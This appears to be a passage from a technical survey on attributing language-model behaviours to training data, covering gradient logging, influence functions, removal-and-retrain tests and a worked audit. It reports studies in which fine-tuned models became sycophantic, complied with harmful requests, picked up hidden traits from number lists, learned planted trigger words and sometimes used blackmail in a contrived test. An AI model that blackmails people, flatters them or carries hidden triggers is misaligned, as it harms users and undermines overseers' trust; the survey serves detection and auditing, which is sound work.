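Researchers disagree about how much of a model's sycophancy comes from DPO. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on the open models Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 after each stage of training. In all nine comparisons, the model's score after SFT was at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

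One of the tests, like that of Blank and colleagues, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer. Olmo 3's rate rose only from 60.5 percent after SFT to 63.8 percent after DPO. However, the pushback was stronger than in Blank and colleagues' test and included justifications and citations. DPO may therefore have made the model easier to sway with a bare remark, while detailed rebuttals often worked even before DPO. In both studies, Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to abandon a correct answer after DPO.

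If Yang and colleagues are right, even a complete account of the DPO data would explain only an increase in sycophancy, and an overseer would have to look to earlier training stages to explain the rest. They found that the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy, according to the models' activations, were all SFT datasets. But they note that such associations don't prove causation.

### When the evidence is unreadable

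Sometimes attribution finds the right data, but people can't see anything wrong with it. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from output that seems unrelated to it. Weckbecker and colleagues fine-tuned teacher models to favour a certain animal and had them write short lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists became more likely to name that animal as their favourite.

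For a Qwen model whose teacher favoured dogs, training on the 30 percent of lists that EK-FAC ranked highest produced the full preference, while training on the lowest-ranked lists produced a much weaker one. The method worked less well for elephants. For Olmo 3 7B, ranking whole lists made almost no difference except for dogs. Scoring individual numbers worked better. In the Qwen model with the preference for dogs, training on the highest-ranked 10 percent of tokens had as much effect as training on the full dataset.

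A person who read those tokens would still learn nothing about dogs. The developer would have to remove the data based on the score alone, then retrain the model to find out whether the score was right.

### Replacing examples instead of deleting them

After examples are deleted, the remaining data can still teach the model the same behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) compares deleting examples with replacing them. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, using either the original responses or new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the Gemini responses, the model often doubted that the year was really 2026, and it sometimes used blackmail in a highly contrived test. With the original responses, neither trait persisted.

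The confusion about dates depended mainly on 734 prompts for which at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and the original responses for the others was enough to produce the confusion. Using the original responses for the 734 prompts and Gemini's for the others removed it. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the others, the confusion hardly changed. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts whose responses involved role-play.

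Whether a set of examples is necessary can depend on what replaces it. Without the date prompts, the model apparently learned from the rest of Gemini's responses how to treat dates. The original responses taught it something different about dates. This may also be why, in OLMo 2, swapping the labels of the top pairs worked better than removing them.

Nearly every small addition of Gemini's responses to the original data increased blackmail, including one that covered only 89 prompts. The role-play prompts were therefore not the only sufficient set.

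### When tracing can work, and what to do when it can't

Tracing has worked best for narrow behaviours that the model learned in a recent training stage from a distinctive source. Refusal in Olmo 3, harmful compliance in OLMo 2 and the planted examples of bad financial advice all fit this description fairly well. Tracing has failed for behaviours that the model had already learned or could pick up from almost any part of the data.

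An overseer can often find out which situation applies before running attribution. Comparing the models saved before and after each training stage shows when the behaviour appeared. If the earlier model also shows it when prompted to act as an assistant, filtering the later data will probably not remove it. The overseer can also fine-tune on an unrelated slice of the data, such as coding problems. If the behaviour still appears, it does not depend on the examples that display it.

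When single examples can't explain a behaviour, the overseer can examine whole sources. A preference dataset may have hundreds of thousands of pairs but responses from only a few dozen models. In the OLMo 2 experiment, removing the responses of four out of 20 models reduced harmful compliance more than removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs did. But it must also have removed much more data, about 37 percent if all 20 models had contributed equally. Each of the four ranking methods also picked a different set of four models, so it wasn't obvious which ones to remove. Developers already trace some problems to whole datasets. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

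An overseer can also test the teacher models. Running the same sycophancy test on Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B would have revealed the problem in Olmo 3's data before training, although nothing in the pairs looked wrong. Blank and colleagues recommend taking preferred and rejected responses from models with similar rates of sycophancy. They suggest having a judge choose from a large pool of models. The half of Olmo 3's data made roughly this way produced less than half of the increase. If a teacher has a known fault, the developer can replace its responses on the relevant prompts with another model's, as the researchers at Google DeepMind did.

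Such tests cover only the behaviours that someone thinks to measure. Xiao and Aranguri also compared random test prompts with random preference pairs and grouped them by similarity, and one of the clusters revealed the increase in harmful compliance. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* continued this work on Olmo 3's preference data. According to Ai2, which develops Olmo, it found that preference training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change that nobody would have tested for.

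Checking the influential fine-tuning examples won't help with a behaviour the base model already had, since it did not come from them. For sycophancy, Yang and colleagues recommend selecting and supplementing data throughout training, starting with pretraining. An overseer would then have to audit far more text than any fine-tuning set contains.

Tracing a behaviour to its training data requires access to the data and a record of where it came from. Ai2 says its publication of individual preference pairs made it possible to identify the ones linked to harmful compliance. The published data for Tülu 3 doesn't specify which model wrote each response, so Blank and colleagues could not calculate how much the models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses differed in sycophancy. Recording the source of each response takes a developer very little effort when the data is new, but the source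 may be impossible to reconstruct later.

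## How to detect that a training run rests on a few examples

A developer can check whether a training run depends on a few examples in four steps, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Log each example's gradient length and change in loss during training, and compute the top 1 percent share and the effective number over time. This tests whether a few examples are dominant in the run as a whole.
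2. Choose a behaviour and rank the examples by attribution. This tests whether a few are dominant for that behaviour, and it supplies a list of suspects.
3. Remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and compare with random removal. This tests whether they are necessary.
4. Train on the top-ranked examples alone. This tests whether they are sufficient.

An even gradient log is no reason to stop after the first step, since a rare behaviour may still depend on a few examples.

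### Logging gradients

Ordinary training software averages the gradients in a batch without keeping the gradient of each example. Attribution libraries can add this record to an existing training loop. *dattri-LLM* (2026) captures each example's gradient as the loop computes it, and *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that can store these gradients on disk. A developer can more easily record how an example's loss changes from one epoch to the next, but that change reflects everything the model learned in between, not just what it learned from that example.

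The developer should compute both measures for single steps and for totals over longer stretches, since a different example may dominate each step. Concentration also tends to rise as a model learns the easy examples, so a reading from late in training is more informative when compared with one from a similar run at the same stage.

An example can produce a long gradient without teaching the model anything useful. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that when gradient length suddenly jumped, the batch often contained long, repetitive sequences. The same sequence could cause a jump in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one ordering of the data but not another. Filtering out such sequences eliminated many of the jumps.

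Logging every 50th step takes about 2 percent of the extra work of logging every step. But if the model picks up a behaviour within ten consecutive steps, the log has a 20 percent chance of including any of them. A developer who saves checkpoints can test each one for the behaviour, find the interval in which it appeared, and rerun training over that interval while logging every step.

### Making attribution affordable

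The gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so 10,000 gradients would need 140 terabytes. Random projection reduces the storage needed by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of m numbers. The cosine similarity between two gradients stays about the same after projection, with an error of roughly 1/√m. The error is about 0.09 with 128 numbers and about 0.004 with 65,536. Nautiyal found that the error with 128 numbers was comparable to the signal in a reinforcement learning experiment.

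Keeping only a slice of the gradient is not an adequate substitute, because the slice can omit the relevant parameters. An early version of Nautiyal's code kept the gradient for only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary and none of the tokens involved in the behaviour.

Influence functions need more care because they also invert the curvature matrix. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, proved that without damping, m must be at least the number of directions in which the loss has any curvature. In a large model, that can be about the number of training examples. With damping λ, the required m instead grows with the effective dimension:

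d = sum of c / (c + λ)

where c is the curvature in each direction. Suppose 10 directions have a curvature of 100, 990 have a curvature of 0.01, and λ is 1. Then d is 9.9 + 9.8, or about 20, instead of 1,000. More damping makes projection easier, but it also makes the scores less sensitive to directions with little curvature.

Small projections can lose much of the signal. In tests with GPT-2 small in *LoRIF*, keeping a sixteenth as many numbers per example lowered the correlation between predicted and actual retraining results from 0.31 to 0.14. LoRIF compresses the projected gradients further. For Olmo 3 7B, this cut storage from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes and the time to answer 1,000 queries from 13 minutes to 36 seconds, with slightly worse attribution. The initial pass over the training data is still slow, taking about 70 hours for the uncompressed version.

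Small proxy models can reduce the compute needed for both ranking and retraining. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally correlated well with those of a 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much compute, but a 40-million-parameter model was a poor guide on two of six tests. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small models' rankings of datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with large models' rankings when the small models were trained at standard learning rates, and above 0.92 when they were trained at much lower rates.

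These studies compared whole datasets, which is easier than predicting the effect of removing a hundred examples. A proxy may also fail to learn the behaviour, or learn it from different examples.

### What a ranking can miss

Repetition in the data hurts some attribution methods much more than others. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tuned a model on made-up facts, each stated in N differently worded documents, and measured the share of those documents that each method ranked in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent for TRAK, a method based on random projection, and from 70 to 45 percent for EK-FAC.

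Ordinary gradients also hide what the model has already learned. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

gradient of cross-entropy loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the very token that states the fact may barely affect the score. Using the gradient of the log-odds instead removes the factor. In a removal test on a separate set of real facts, this raised the loss of factual accuracy from 8 to 40 percent for TRAK and improved EK-FAC as well.

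*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores change when the training data is reshuffled, so a list of suspected influential examples from one run may omit examples that would rank high in another.

### BehaviorTrace

BehaviorTrace (October 2026), a small single-author study, shows how attribution can appear to work without finding the cause. Nautiyal trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the habit. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus reward for containing QZXBT. The rollouts that earned the bonus were the known cause.

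The first test gave all rollouts in a step the same gradient, so in effect it ranked steps. Nautiyal took as many top-ranked rollouts as there were true causes and checked what share of them were causes. Random ranking would score about 0.09, and the targeted attribution methods scored between 0.38 and 0.42. But ranking by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, scored 0.42, 0.40 and 0.39 in three training runs, and did at least as well as the best targeted method in two of them.

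GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, and the bonus made rewards differ. Gradient size therefore identified the steps in which the model was learning anything, and the targeted methods did little more than that. Among the early steps that had a gradient, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. They had little room to do better because rollouts that share a gradient can't be told apart.

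Another baseline, restricted to late rollouts, scored zero because all the causes came early. An audit that samples the wrong steps would fail the same way.

Nautiyal then computed separate gradients for new rollouts sampled from a saved checkpoint of each run. The measure was how often a rollout with QZXBT outranked one without it from the same group, with 0.5 as chance. In the third run, fluency alone, meaning the average log probability of a rollout's tokens, scored 0.72, while the direction of the gradient scored at most 0.67. By then, 82 to 93 percent of responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was simply unusual for the model. After a correction for fluency, the results changed from run to run:

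| Basis of the ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gradient size | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Even a fresh set of rollouts from the second run's model lowered the score for direction from 0.62 to 0.53.

Retraining could confirm a cause that the rankings could not reliably find. In a closely matched earlier setup, where the bonus applied throughout training, removing the boosted rollouts and retraining lowered the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30. Removing the same number of random rollouts left it unchanged each time.

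### Controls for a ranking

Given these results, the developer should rank the examples by gradient size alone and by fluency alone, and trust attribution only if it beats both rankings. The developer should also repeat the attribution ranking with several training seeds and, in reinforcement learning, several sets of rollouts, because a confidence interval from one run leaves out the variation between runs.

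As a last control, the developer plants a few examples that teach a harmless nonsense habit and checks whether attribution ranks them near the top for that habit. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its ranking for the real behaviour. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a planted word is easy to find and a behaviour like sycophancy has no such marker. A plain text search would have found QZXBT, and keyword search also did well on the made-up facts.

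The description of the behaviour should come from real outputs. In BehaviorTrace, the gradient of the QZXBT tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 with a target built from actual responses, but the similarity was near zero or negative when the target was made by putting QZXBT at the start of a reply.

### Removing examples and retraining

Before starting new training runs, the developer can use Chang and colleagues' one-step test to check whether a training step on the top-ranked examples strengthens the behaviour more than a step on random ones. In a similar test in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), random examples scored lowest. This kind of test measures only local influence, so it can't replace retraining.

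The main difficulty is noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the variance between runs on the same data with the variance due to training on different subsets. The ratio was 3.43 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for a text classifier. If the ratio is λ and R runs are averaged for each subset, then

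measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

With λ = 3.43, a perfect attribution method would have a measured correlation of only 0.48 if each subset is trained on once, and 0.77 if each is trained on five times. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from how much runs on the same subset disagree, using as few as two runs per subset, and correct for it. This let them reproduce the usual five-run score just as accurately with two to five times fewer runs.

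Pairing the runs also helps. *LoRIF* gave both runs in each pair the same starting weights and order of examples, and deleted the chosen example from its batch without moving any others. Even with pairing, it used 50 seeds to measure the effects of deleting single examples, which took 2,550 runs of a small model. Deleting a group usually has a larger effect, so measuring it should take fewer runs.

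Random removal should also be repeated, preferably with a different random set each time. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) discarded a random 5 percent of rollouts during GRPO training with partly corrupted rewards. Accuracy averaged 41 percent over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With that much variation, a single random-removal run could have made almost any targeted removal look good or bad by comparison.

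Comparing only averages can also miss an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) gives an example in which removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A developer worried about rare failures should also compare the spread of results.

If removing the top-ranked examples has no effect, other examples may substitute for them, or the ranking may have missed the important ones. Removing several amounts, such as 1, 5 and 20 percent, can help distinguish these cases. If the effect appears only when many top-ranked examples are removed, and removing the same number at random does nothing, substitutes are the likelier explanation.

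### Training on the top-ranked examples alone

To test whether the top-ranked examples are enough to produce the effect, the developer trains the same starting model on only those examples, repeating them until the number of gradient steps matches the original run. This test also needs a comparison run on a random subset of the same size. In the experiments on bad career advice, training on a random 5 percent of the data caused slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, so misalignment from a chosen 5 percent would not have shown that those examples were special.

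If training on the suspect examples alone doesn't reproduce the behavior, that doesn't prove they are harmless. Clarke and colleagues' weak poison made the model answer in German only when they mixed it with clean data. A better test in such cases is to add the suspect examples to unrelated data and compare the result with training on the unrelated data alone.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples, and the model then recommends one airline in 40 percent of its answers about travel, up from 2 percent before. The data includes 50 planted examples that teach a nonsense word.

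In the gradient log, 100 examples have an average gradient length of 50 over the whole run, and the other 9,900 have an average of 1. If lengths within each group are equal, the top 1 percent of examples account for 5,000 / 14,900, or 34 percent, of the total length, and the effective number of examples is 14,900² / 259,900, or about 850. The developer reads the 100 examples and finds that 70 contain long strings of repeated characters and only five mention travel. The run is concentrated in a few examples, but apparently not in ones about airlines.

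The developer then ranks the examples by attribution. For the nonsense word, 44 of the 50 planted examples appear in the top 50, compared with at most three when the examples are ranked by gradient size or fluency. So attribution can find a simple cause in this run. For the airline habit, the top 100 examples account for 20 percent of the positive influence, and the list is much the same across three seeds.

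The next step is to retrain the model five times on each dataset. The runs on 100 examples use as many gradient steps as the full run. The table shows the share of travel answers that recommend the airline, for two possible outcomes.

| Training data | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 examples | 40% | 40% |
| Without 100 random examples | 39% | 39% |
| Without the 100 longest gradients | 41% | 41% |
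| Without the 100 top-ranked examples | 8% | 37% |
| The 100 top-ranked examples alone | 35% | 36% |
| 100 random examples alone | 3% | 4% |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 4 × √(2/5), or about 2.5 points. In the first outcome, removing the top-ranked examples lowers the rate by 31 points more than removing random examples does, which is far more than chance would explain. The top-ranked examples are necessary for most of the habit and nearly sufficient to produce it. The developer can read all 100, correct or delete them, and expect the habit to mostly disappear.

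In the second outcome, the difference is only 2 points, which could easily be chance. The top-ranked examples are still nearly sufficient to produce the habit, so the ranking did find relevant data, but other data in the set also produces it. Deleting the 100 would therefore not solve the problem. The developer then searches by source and finds 500 examples that a contractor had rewritten from one airline's website. Removing all 500 lowers the rate to 4 percent, while removing 500 random examples leaves it at 39 percent.

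If the 100 random examples in the last row had also brought the rate to 36 percent on their own, that would probably mean the model had the habit before fine-tuning or could pick it up from almost any of the data. Searching for a particular source would then be unlikely to help.

### Errors in both directions

An audit can overstate concentration, because long gradients may cancel out. The effective number ignores direction, so two additional measures are useful. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the gradients occupy, by applying the formula for the effective number to the variation along each independent direction. The other measure is the length of the summed gradients divided by the sum of their individual lengths. The table compares 100 gradients of equal length.

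| Directions of the gradients | Effective number | Participation ratio | Length of sum / sum of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Half opposed to the other half | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| All at right angles | 100 | 100 | 0.1 |

*SALT* (2026) uses the participation ratio in this way for GRPO, together with a separate measure of how strongly the rollouts' updates add up, because the ratio alone doesn't show whether the updates reinforce or cancel each other. But few directions don't necessarily mean few examples. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* found that the gradients in a group occupied about two directions whether the group had two, four or eight rollouts.

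Comparing an example's gradient with that of its whole batch can hide a conflict, because the batch includes the example itself. Suppose an example's gradient has length 10, and the other gradients in the batch sum to a vector of length 5 in the opposite direction. The dot product of the example's gradient with the batch total is 100 − 50 = 50, which looks like agreement. Without the example's own contribution, it is −50. Jia and colleagues found that this contribution was the larger component of such scores throughout one GRPO experiment, so an auditor should leave it out when looking for gradients that oppose the rest.

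The opposite error is to miss concentration because the influence is spread over near-copies. If the contractor's 500 examples equally share all the influence on the airline habit, the effective number is 500, and the top 1 percent of the dataset holds only 20 percent of the influence. The effective number drops to 1 if the auditor first adds up the influence by source. Deduplication software may miss these examples if their wording differs, so the auditor should also group examples by source and by gradient direction.
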